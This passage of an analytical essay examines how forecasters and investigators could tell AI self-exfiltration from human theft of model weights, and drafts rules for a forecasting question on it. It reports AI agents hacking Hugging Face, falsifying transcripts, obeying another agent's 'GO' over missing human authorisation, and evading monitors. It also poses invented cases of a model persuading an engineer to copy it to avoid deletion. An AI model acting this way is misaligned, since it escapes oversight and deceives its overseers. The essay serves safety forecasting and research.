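The operator reportedly came forward later, anonymously, and denied having told the agent to write the attack article. The denial may well be true, but the operator had an obvious reason to make it and controlled the messages that could confirm or disprove it. Shambaugh had mainly the operator's word on whether anyone had directed the article, whereas OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' instructions. Even if the agent thought of the article unprompted, a person had set the agent up and was responsible for keeping it running,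 so it was not persisting on its own.

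## How likely each explanation is before and after the evidence

When the records are incomplete, as they were for the agent that attacked Shambaugh, an investigator has to rely partly on how common each explanation is. If a closed model turned up on an unknown server today, a person would probably have taken it there. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much more likely theft or leaking by a person is than self-exfiltration, although it may seem possible to derive one from several forecasts.

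### What the published estimates measure

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the security estimates for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The estimates cover OpenBrain and DeepCent, which stand for the leading American and Chinese AI companies. Dean puts the chance that OpenBrain's best model successfully copies itself out of the company's systems at under 1 per cent in December 2026, 4 per cent in August 2027 and 30 per cent in December 2027. For DeepCent's model, the December 2027 estimate is 10 per cent.

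Dean started from a January 2025 poll of about ten participants in an online security workshop. They estimated that a model would have to be able to solve hacking problems that take the fastest expert team about 300 days before it could copy itself out of a data centre that can withstand ordinary operations by state hackers. Dean then projected when each company's models would reach roughly that level, and lowered the chances of success to allow for the size of the weights and for heavy security. For example, the poll implied a 50 per cent chance for DeepCent's model in December 2027, which Dean cut to 10 per cent, a figure based on judgement.

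These are the chances that a model would succeed if it tried, so they leave out how likely it is to try. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of trying and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding if it did, the risk would be 3 per cent.

The figures for 2026 may also be out of date. Dean expected the best model of December 2026 to complete half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team five hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that by June agents were completing some software projects that take experts days or weeks, including finding security flaws, as long as progress was easy to check. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests Dean's timetable was too slow.

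For theft, Dean reports a poll of 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one of them (78 per cent) agreed that a state "will most likely" steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030. That figure is the share who agreed, not the probability of theft. All 27 could have agreed if each had thought the chance was 60 per cent. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's weights in early 2027, but Dean gives no probability for this. An automated trader on Manifold nevertheless cited that date as a reason to expect no theft in 2026.

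For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to see whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment inside the company. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it robust. It judged that they couldn't have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

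METR gives no probability. Agents secretly using their own company's computers would meet its definition even if no weights left the company. METR also acknowledges that companies could redact private information or withdraw from the assessment without public notice, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant.

Newer surveys cover broader outcomes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Respondents came through professional networks, so the sample may over-represent people who already considered AI important. Respondents may also have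 had different events in mind from one another. For example, 39 per cent ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats, and that could happen without any model leaving its data centre.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected the causes to be cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an escaped copy.

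| Estimate | Must weights leave the developer? | Must the model act without direction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dean, self-exfiltration** | Yes | Yes | Under 1% in December 2026, 30% in December 2027 |
| **Dean, workshop poll** | Yes | No, a state steals them | 78% agreed that it will most likely happen before 2030 |
| **METR, rogue deployment** | No | Yes | Plausible if small, with no probability |
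| **Tkeshelashvili and colleagues** | No | Not specified | Median of 33% within ten years |
| **Forecasting Research Institute** | No | No | Median of 62% among experts by the end of 2050 |

Dividing Dean's 78 per cent for theft by the 1 per cent for self-exfiltration in April 2027 gives a meaningless estimate of how much more likely theft is. The first number is a share of people and covers every American company until 2030, while the second is one model's chance of success at one date. The market price of 41 per cent on Manifold for an announced theft and the 7 per cent forecast on Metaculus for a confirmed exit in July 2026 can't be divided either, because they also depend on what companies disclose.

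### Why a person is the likelier culprit

People have released closed models without permission before, and no closed model is publicly known to have exfiltrated itself. But there are few known cases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. LLaMA and miqu don't contradict this finding if they were leaks rather than thefts. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, though, so these cases are poor precedents for a model kept only on its company's machines.

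Two cases are also too few to justify very long odds. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to predict from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each kind. Two exits caused by people and none caused by models become three and one, so the odds are only 3 to 1 that a person will cause the next exit. Even those odds give the two cases too much weight for current models, because LLaMA and miqu had no realistic way to copy themselves.

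The better argument is based on how many people want the weights and have a way to get them. Dean adapts RAND's five classes of attacker, which range from hobbyists with up to $1,000 to the most capable states with up to $1 billion. The second-highest class, state-sponsored groups with budgets of up to $10 million, carries out more than 100 operations a year worldwide, though presumably few target AI companies.

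Insiders could also leak or steal a model. Dean's forecast assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with model weights at the end of 2024. It also assumes that about five of the 1,000 employees with access to the company's research secrets were passing them to the other side, roughly the rate of spying on the Manhattan Project.

A human thief can also plan in private, whereas current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so the company can read their plans. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR says monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

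Evidence about motive supports the same conclusion. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work, but it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A model that cheats to pass a test usually has no use for a copy of its weights elsewhere.

### Why the odds may be shifting

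METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months of its assessment. After the July break-in, Platformer quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as saying that in six months leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. Barry (2026) points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that, before the attack, expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had suggested that models could carry out such an attack.

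*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from both companies got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. These incidents show that models can break into real systems, but none is known to have involved model weights leaving the developer.

Better security could also narrow the gap. In Dean's scenario, OpenBrain cuts the number of employees with access to its recent secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later, which leaves fewer people to bribe. But the model stays inside the data centre and may write most of the security code, so it could find flaws in the defences or add back doors.

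But better hacking by AI also helps human thieves, so the risk of theft may rise alongside the risk of self-exfiltration. Banerjee considers whether AI could enable many less skilled groups to steal weights, but thinks this very unlikely and worries more about states. If thieves and models improve at the same rate, the odds of theft relative to self-exfiltration stay the same even as both risks grow.

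The odds also depend on which copies are found. In one of the polls that Dean used, participants gave a 47 per cent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a leading American model in 2027. If a state keeps its copy hidden, a resolver has nothing to classify. Suppose that human exits outnumber model exits by 50 to 1, but investigators find a tenth of the copies that people took and half of those that models took. The odds that a person took any given copy that was found are then only 10 to 1. Public leaks raise those odds, because everyone hears about them.

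### Updating the odds

Odds of 50 to 1 for human exit mean that people are responsible for 50 exits out of every 51, which leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the model did it. Odds set before looking at the evidence in a particular case are called prior odds. The strength of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here means the probability of seeing it after a model exit divided by the probability of seeing it after a human exit. The rule for combining them is:

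odds of model exit after the evidence = odds of model exit before × likelihood ratio

The company and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Alder finds its model on the server in Rotterdam, and this time the logs show that an agent's own account copied the weights and no employee's account was involved. If that evidence is five times as likely after a model exit as after a human exit, the odds in favor of a human exit fall from 50:1 to 10:1.

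Investigators then learn that the copy pays its own server bills. A fair estimate is that this is twice as likely after a model exit as after a human exit, because a thief can also leave a copy running unattended. The odds against model exit were 10 to 1 and are now 5 to 1, which gives a 17 per cent chance that the model took itself out. Treating the evidence as 20 times likelier after a model exit would overstate it and give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of model exit, a 67 per cent chance.

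The same calculation is easier to follow with 510 imaginary exits:

| Cases that fit the evidence so far | A person took the weights | The model took the weights | Chance of model exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All exits** | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| **No human account in the logs** (10% of human exits, 50% of model exits) | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| **The copy also pays its own bills, ratio of 20** (4% and 80% of the remaining cases) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
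| **The copy also pays its own bills, ratio of 2** (40% and 80% of the remaining cases) | 20 | 4 | 17% |

The ratio of 20 goes wrong because it compares unattended copies with attended ones, when the question is who took the weights out. To correct it, let s be the share of stolen or leaked copies that people leave running unattended, and assume for simplicity that every self-exfiltrated copy runs unattended. The likelihood ratio for exit is then:

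1 / (s + (1 − s)/20)

The ratio falls from 20 if thieves never leave copies unattended (s = 0) to 1 if they always do (s = 1), in which case the bills don't help distinguish model exit from human exit. The ratio is 2 if a little under half of stolen copies run unattended. If only a tenth do, the ratio is about 7 and the chance of model exit rises to 41 per cent. Human exit remains more likely as long as people leave more than one copy in 19 unattended.

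Nobody knows the real share, but the earlier evidence is relevant to it. A thief who used an agent to copy the weights is probably more willing than most to let an agent run the copy. Alder therefore can't simply multiply in a ratio for thieves in general, because the logs are evidence about this particular thief.

The *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario from May 2025, shows how common such cases might become. In it, people deliberately release many of the first "rogue" AIs, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 are running. Of these, 70 per cent exist to earn money, and most of those send it to whoever released them. The scenario is fiction, and its first rogue AIs come from an open-weight model. But in a world like that, the fact that an agent pays its own bills would be very weak evidence of how its weights got out.

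The starting odds matter just as much. Someone who believes the odds against model exit have narrowed to 5 to 1 would reach even odds after reading the logs. The bills would then raise the chance of model exit to 67 per cent, even with the fairer likelihood ratio of 2.

If the odds start at 50 to 1 against model exit, an investigator needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 950 to become 95 per cent sure of it. Alder's logs have a ratio of 5, so the remaining evidence needs a ratio of 190. A harness record that shows the agent planning the copy unprompted might be that strong. However, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. If one thief in 100 could produce an equally convincing forgery, the record's ratio could not exceed 100, and the probability of model exit in Alder's case could not exceed about 91 per cent.

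### How a few wrong labels distort the answer

When self-exfiltration is much rarer than leaks and theft, even a low error rate can produce many false reports of escape. Suppose that over many years people leak or steal 5,000 models and 100 models exfiltrate themselves, again a ratio of 50 to 1. If a resolver recognises every real self-exfiltration but mislabels 2 per cent of the leaks and thefts as escapes, it will record 100 false escapes and 100 real ones, so half of the recorded escapes will be false.

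Mistakes in the other direction distort the record much less. If the resolver mislabelled 2 per cent of the real escapes as thefts, the record would omit two escapes.

The same thing happens to a single forecasting question. If the chance of a human exit this year is 20 per cent and the chance of a self-exfiltration is 0.4 per cent, a 2 per cent mislabelling rate adds another 0.4 points to the chance of a YES. A forecaster who accounts for this should answer about 0.8 per cent, and a reader who takes that as the risk of escape will think the risk is twice what it is. To keep false escapes to a tenth of the real ones, the resolver could mislabel no more than 0.2 per cent of human exits. If human exits were only five times as likely as self-exfiltrations, a 2 per cent rate would be low enough.

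### How much to believe the developer

A developer's explanation is evidence too, and its likelihood ratio depends on what the company would have said if the truth were different. A company might prefer to blame a thief because that makes it a victim and it doesn't have to admit that it couldn't control its own product. It might prefer to blame the model if the real cause was a careless employee or poor security, or if a powerful model would impress customers and investors.

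After the logs, the odds were 10 to 1 that Alder's case was a human exit. Suppose Alder now announces that its model escaped. If it would announce this after 80 per cent of model exits and 2 per cent of human exits, the likelihood ratio is 40 and the chance of model exit rises to 80 per cent. If Alder is so keen to hide its weak security that it would blame the model after 20 per cent of human exits, the likelihood ratio is only 4 and the chance rises to 29 per cent.

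When a company is reluctant to admit that a model escaped, an admission is stronger evidence that one did. If the odds start at 10 to 1 in favour of a human cause, and the company would blame the model after 30 per cent of escapes but only 0.5 per cent of exits caused by people, an admission is 60 times as likely after an escape and raises the chance of one to 86 per cent. The company's denials are very weak evidence because it would often blame a thief even after an escape. If it would do so after 95 per cent of thefts and 60 per cent of escapes, blaming a thief moves the odds in favour of a human cause only from 10 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

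In July 2026, OpenAI had motives both to overstate and to underplay the incident. According to the Associated Press headline on O'Brien's article, the company blamed the hack on "its AI models going rogue". A day later, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames management in its title and warns that inflated claims can obscure what AI is really changing. Blaming the models can draw attention away from the people who chose the test and switched off the safeguards.

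The admission was still damaging. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing and state attorneys general told it to keep its records, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Blaming the models also did not clear the company, because IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned it that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

The admission also came after Hugging Face had announced an attack by AI agents. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, thinks OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its part. If so, the disclosure is poor evidence that OpenAI would volunteer the next incident, particularly one with no outside victim. OpenAI's account of the break-in is more credible, though, because Hugging Face could have contradicted any false statement about its own servers. Hugging Face could not check what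 the agents had been told to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test prompts said, since a model following a badly worded instruction can appear to be acting by itself. In this case, the outside investigators read the prompts.

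## A draft question tested against known and invented cases

The writer of a forecasting question can decide in advance how much weight to give a developer's statements, what "escape" means, and how the question resolves if nobody finds the cause. The draft proposed below, which no platform has run, consists of five yes-or-no questions that share one set of rules. Metaculus calls this format a question group. The forecasts in a group don't have to add up to 100 per cent, which suits this subject because a theft and a self-exfiltration could both happen in the same period.

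### The draft

"Will a closed AI model get out of its developer's control in 2027 or 2028, and will any copy keep itself running?"

1. Eligible models. The developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and has not published the weights. If the developer started from a published model, the training behind that model does not count.
2. Exit. A working copy of the weights reaches a person or machine that the developer has not authorised to hold it. A compressed or unfinished copy counts if it can answer requests, and it does not have to run after it leaves. Further copying from a copy that is already out is not a new exit.
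3. Cause. It is a human exit if a person carried out or directed the copying, unless a model tricked that person into copying the weights unknowingly. It is a model exit if an AI model did the copying without human direction, or tricked a person into doing it. If the panel cannot tell, the label is "cause not established".
4. Autonomous persistence. For 30 days in a row, a copy that has left, or a chain of copies that started one another, keeps running while no person directs or maintains it. At least once in that time, it obtains computing power by its own action, for example by paying for a server or moving to a new one. Instructions and money that a person gave it before the 30 days do not matter. A person maintains a copy by paying its bills (even through an automatic charge), supplying new credentials, or repairing or restarting its software.
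5. Human direction. A person directs an action by telling a model to do it, by setting a task that plainly requires it, or by arranging for the model to do it, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. An order that passes from one agent to another belongs to whoever first wrote it. Giving a model a wider task, running a risky test or switching off safeguards is not direction.
6. Accepted evidence. The panel may use published findings and charges from courts and government bodies, reports by outside investigators who examined the original records and who disclose payments and redactions, files and records that outsiders can check for themselves, and the developer's own statements. News stories and incident databases count only as a route to such evidence. Matching answers alone do not show that weights have left.
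7. Standard of proof. The panel must be at least 95 per cent sure. The developer's statement can be enough to show that a copy got out. To name the cause, or to find that nobody was running the copy, the panel also needs evidence about that particular copy from a source other than the developer. General odds, such as how often people rather than models take weights, do not count.
8. Dates. The exit, and any 30 days of autonomous persistence, must fall between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, when forecasting closes. Evidence counts if it is public by 31 December 2029, and nothing that appears later changes the result.
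9. Resolution. A panel of three people, whom the platform names before the question opens, decides by majority vote. Separate questions resolve YES if there is at least one human exit, at least one model exit, at least one exit whose cause is not established, at least one case of autonomous persistence, and at least one copy that ran for 30 days without the panel being able to tell whether a person was running it. Each question otherwise resolves NO.

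### What the clauses prevent

Without the size rule, the theft of a minor company's chatbot could settle a question about leading AI. Spelling out the number avoids confusion over whether "10e26" means 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. The rule about published models is needed because many companies train an open-weight model further and keep the result private. The theft of such a model, which may have come close to happening at Fireworks AI, would show little about the security of the leading developers. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, the panel could rely on technical papers and credible outside estimates as well as official statements, as is allowed under Manifold's question on Russian theft.

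The draft defines exit by where the weights are because "loss of control" can cover almost anything. The definition in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* would even cover a customer misusing an ordinary chatbot. The rule on compressed copies removes the doubt that quantisation raised about miqu, and the rule on unfinished copies would have settled what "incomplete models" meant at Fireworks. The rule on further copying keeps downloads like Presser's from counting as new thefts.

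Defining human direction is harder. A Manifold question on AI scams requires confirmation that nobody explicitly instructed the AI to scam anyone. A thief could get round this rule with a vague prompt, so the draft also covers people who arrange for a model to act. Agents can give each other orders, so the draft traces orders back to whoever first gave them. When Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents from the July 2026 incident, nine had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. No person had authorised anything, but the first agent then reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

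OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed", even though its staff chose the test and switched off the safeguards. The draft question follows that usage because, if running a risky test counted as direction, almost no self-exfiltration from a laboratory could qualify as a model exit.

The 30-day rule excludes a worm that spreads and disappears within a day. The copy must also obtain computing power for itself. Otherwise, a chatbot that a thief left running on a server prepaid for a year would qualify.

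The evidence clause requires outside investigators to disclose redactions because these investigators usually work on the developer's terms. For example, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They took no payment, and stated that the text noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Records that another organisation holds are better evidence, such as the log of more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face analysed.

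Manifold's loss-of-control question lists incident databases among its accepted sources. These databases look authoritative but may add no evidence. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is a database entry with an AI-written summary, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official views. A resolver searching for an escape could easily mistake the title for official confirmation of one, although nobody has shown that any weights left OpenAI.

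The standard of proof has to exclude general odds. If people are responsible for 50 of every 51 exits, a panel that relied on that figure would be 98 per cent sure of a human cause before investigating, and would count every unexplained copy as a human exit. The draft also requires more proof than Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights …*, which resolves on what the company discloses and believes. A company's belief is reasonable evidence that its weights are gone, since it gains little by inventing such a loss, but the company may have strong reasons to prefer one culprit over another.

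Evidence about the cause often arrives late. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report reveals that agents in a training run had reached the internet without permission on 26 May, three months before the report appeared. A year should be enough for most investigations, though the question would still miss a theft that a company kept secret for longer.

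The deadline for evidence also prevents arguments about reopening the result. Metaculus sometimes resolves a question again after finding that the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. Under the draft, a confession in 2031 would be new information, so it would not change the resolution.

Metaculus forms panels called Resolution Councils only for questions it thinks could be among the top 1 per cent in impact, so it might not provide one for this draft. A single administrator could apply the same rules, but would have to read investigators' reports and might need much more than fifteen minutes. All the definitions belong in the resolution criteria, because Metaculus doesn't resolve questions from the background text. Publishing rulings on foreseeable cases at the start is also wise, since clarifying a question after people have forecast on it can unfairly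 lower their scores.

### The draft applied to real cases

The table ignores the dates and the size rule, which would exclude LLaMA and miqu, in order to test everything else.

| Case | Exit | Autonomous persistence | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA, 2023** | Human exit | No, people ran the copies | An outsider found a recipient's personal link in the torrent, and LLaMA had no means of acting |
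| **miqu, 2024** | Cause not established | No, people ran the copies | Only the developer explained how the file got out |
| **OpenAI's agents, July 2026** | No exit | No | No accepted evidence shows that weights left |
| **Palisade Research's replication test** | No exit | No | The developer had published the weights |

The miqu ruling is contestable. Mensch blamed a customer's employee, nobody contradicted him, and models in January 2024 were poor at long tasks. A panel member could reasonably count that weakness as support for his account and vote for human exit. On a strict reading, the weakness is not evidence about this particular copy, so his account still lacks the required second source. The draft is meant for future cases, in which an agent could have uploaded the file, so the strict reading makes sense even though it looks pedantic for 2024.

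For July 2026, the draft question resolves the same way whether the weights stayed put or left undetected. If investigators had shown before the deadline that one of the agents copied out a model while trying to cheat on its test, the copying would have counted as a model exit, because the staff who set the test had not directed it.

The Palisade test would also fail because the researchers told the agents to replicate, which is human direction, and because the longest chain ran for under three hours. If Alder, the invented company, let the same researchers test its closed model on their own machines, there would still be no exit, because the researchers would have permission to hold the copy.

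### Invented cases that mix people and models

Suppose a thief steals Alder's model, installs it in a harness with a cryptocurrency wallet, tells it to earn money, and never returns. The theft is a human exit. Once the agent has paid for its own server for 30 days, the case also counts as autonomous persistence. The agent is still following the thief's order, but this doesn't count as continued direction because the draft has a clause that disregards earlier instructions. Manifold's question about 50 devices is similar in that it allows a deliberate release but excludes a system that needs further signals from its operator. The case still counts if the agent sends the thief its earnings. He may also be able to switch it off, but under the draft only what he does matters, because what he could have done is much harder to establish.

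In one invented case, an operator buys a stolen copy of Alder's model, runs it as an agent for six months and then gradually loses interest. The 30 days begin after his last instruction or payment. The agent qualifies if it pays its bills from its own earnings, but not if the server company keeps charging his forgotten credit card, because the draft treats an automatic charge as maintenance. He arguably has no more control through that card than a thief has through a wallet he gave away, but investigators can trace the card to a person whose bank can stop the payments.

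A model might get out by persuading someone to copy it. Suppose Alder's model tells an engineer with access to its weights that the company is about to delete it, and she copies them onto a drive out of sympathy. The clause on cause makes this a leak, and so a human exit, because nobody tricked her about what she was copying, even though the idea was the model's. If the model had instead given her a program labelled as a backup tool, and the program had uploaded the weights, it would be a model exit.

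That ruling is practical because messages and files can show whether the engineer knew what was on the drive, but hardly anything can show whether the model's arguments changed her mind. An employee facing prosecution would also have an incentive to say the model talked her into it. Forecasters who care mainly about how models behave may still dislike the ruling, since persuasion might well be easier than hacking for a capable model.

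If a person tells an agent to break into Alder and steal the weights, the theft is a human exit, even if the agent carries out every step. The case is less clear if he types only "find out everything you can about Alder", hoping that the agent will break in. His hope makes him a director under the draft, but the panel would need evidence of it, such as a message to an accomplice. If only the prompt survives, the cause is not established. If he orders the agent to steal Alder's customer list and it also takes the weights, the draft treats this as a model exit, because he didn't ask for the weights and stealing the list didn't require them. Others would hold him responsible for whatever the agent brings back, which is a sensible rule for a criminal court but would hide the fact that the agent decided on its own to take the weights.

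If a model gets out by itself and criminals later take it over, its exit still counts as a model exit, but the criminals' own copies don't count as new exits. Whether the case counts as autonomous persistence depends on when the criminals take control. If they do so on day 12, it doesn't count. If the copy has already run alone for 40 days and paid for its server during that time, the question still resolves YES.

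An agent can also persist on stolen credentials while the weights stay at Alder. It runs from a rented server, sends its prompts to Alder through a stranger's account and pays its own bills for a year. All five questions resolve NO because they require a working copy of the weights, and no copy has left Alder. Alder could end the agent's run by cancelling one account, which would not stop a copy. On an ordinary reading of the title, though, this agent is plainly out of its developer's control. OpenAI's agents came close to this position in July 2026, when they took over a customer's application on another company's cloud service, Modal, and used it as a base for their attacks while the models stayed at OpenAI. A forecast about such agents would need a separate question.

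Finally, suppose the police find Alder's model on a server in Rotterdam, and Alder confirms that the weights match. Alder has already deleted its logs, the name on the server bill is false, and no investigator ever learns who or what copied the file. The question about exits with no established cause resolves YES. The questions about human exit and model exit resolve NO unless another incident meets their criteria.

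### What to do when nobody finds the cause

In the Rotterdam case, most platforms would resolve a question on model exit as NO, annul it, or ask a panel how likely it is that the model got out on its own. Forecasters would have to give a different number under each rule, even if they agreed completely about the risk.

Imagine 100 two-year periods that are all equally risky, with at most one exit in each. The numbers are invented:

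| What happens | Periods out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **No copy gets out** | 70 |
| **A person takes a copy, and investigators prove it** | 18 |
| **A person takes a copy, but nobody can prove it** | 7 |
| **A model takes a copy out, and investigators prove it** | 2 |
| **A model takes a copy out, but nobody can prove it** | 3 |

Metaculus's question on the July 2026 agents resolves unproved cases as NO. This rule is simple and gives everyone a score, but the question is then in effect about the chance of a model exit that somebody also proves. If the true chance of an exit is 5 per cent and the chance of a proved exit is 2 per cent, a good forecaster should answer 2 per cent. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof favours NO, but permits such questions if there is a clear way for them to resolve either way.

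Defaulting to NO can be unfair to a forecaster who saw the event coming. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records the slang term "rulescuck" for someone who loses a bet on a technicality despite being right. More seriously, the forecast can fall while the risk stays the same. If models got better at falsifying records, so that investigators proved only one of the five model exits, the correct forecast would drop from 2 to 1 per cent. It would also drop if a developer kept its records closed. A reader's comment below the essay *…but have the weights left the server* suggests that legislators make independent forensic access a condition of operating at this scale, which would leave fewer cases unproved under any of the rules.

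Annulment removes the ten unproved periods, leaving 90, of which two contain a proved model exit. The forecast should be 2/90, or about 2.2 per cent. It now means the chance of a model exit on the condition that the cause becomes known or no copy gets out. That is an odd thing to want to know, and a reader could easily mistake it for the overall risk. Forecasters also get no score in exactly the cases that are hardest to judge. (Metaculus would call the outcome "Ambiguous", because it annuls questions whose wording has failed and uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. It scores neither.)

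A panel that gives a probability comes closest to the true risk if its members judge well. Models caused three of the ten unproved exits, so a panel with good judgement would answer 30 per cent on average. The forecast should then be 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5 per cent, which is the true figure. But if the panel tended to answer 10 per cent, the forecast should be 3 per cent, and if it tended to answer 60 per cent, the forecast should be 8 per cent. Forecasters would therefore partly be predicting the panel's answers. If there were very little evidence about a particular copy, the members would mostly report their general view of how often models escape, and forecasters who held the same view would score well.

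The draft keeps the rule that the model-exit question resolves to NO by default if the cause is unproved, but it adds a separate question for those cases. With the numbers above, the forecasts would be 2 per cent for a model exit and 10 per cent for an exit whose cause is not established, so the true chance of a model exit is between 2 and 12 per cent. The range is wide because investigators cannot always prove the cause. If models got better at hiding their part, the range would become 1 to 12 per cent, and the second forecast would rise to 11 per cent to reflect the larger share of unproved cases.

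The panel could also publish a probability for each unexplained copy, since it has to study the evidence anyway. Metaculus doesn't resolve yes-or-no questions to a probability, but it could ask a separate numeric question about what probability the panel will give. Readers who trust the panel could use that probability to narrow the range.

### Whether to ask about the cause at all

There is a good case for ignoring how a copy left its developer and asking only whether it runs without anyone in charge. An agent that nobody directs is just as hard to switch off whether it was stolen or left on its own initiative. The Manifold question about 50 devices already works this way. This approach also avoids the most difficult evidence, because investigators who capture a running copy can isolate it and see whether it continues without orders, but they can't go back and observe how it left. It would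 also remove most of the contestable rulings above, including those on the persuaded engineer and the agent that stole more than its master wanted.

The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss the clearest warning. Suppose Alder's model copies itself to a rented server without being told to, and Alder has the server company delete the copy an hour later. A question about operation alone resolves NO because the copy didn't persist. Yet developers, regulators and forecasters would want to know that a leading model had copied itself out of its developer's systems.

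A forecast of autonomous persistence is also hard to act on if it doesn't give the cause. If people take 20 copies for every one that a model takes of itself, and leave one in 20 of theirs running unattended, about half of the unattended copies will have started with a leak or theft. This holds even if every copy that a model takes runs unattended. Better background checks and stricter limits on employees' access would prevent many of these leaks and thefts, but would do much less to stop a model from copying itself. Preventing self-copying calls for tighter limits on agents and training that makes models less likely to try it.

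Dropping the cause also removes less difficulty than it seems to. To show that nobody is running a copy, investigators need weeks of payment and login records from servers that may belong to strangers in several countries. The developer's own logs may be easier to get. Watching a captured copy shows that it can run without orders, but not that nobody was giving it orders before its capture.

The objection is right that people trying to shut down a runaway agent can leave the question of how it got out until later. It is also right that the agent's operation deserves its own question, and the draft lets autonomous persistence resolve YES while the cause of the exit remains unknown. A platform with room for only one question should choose autonomous persistence if its readers mainly want to know whether an agent will be running with nobody in charge, and model exit if they want to know whether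 developers can contain their own models.
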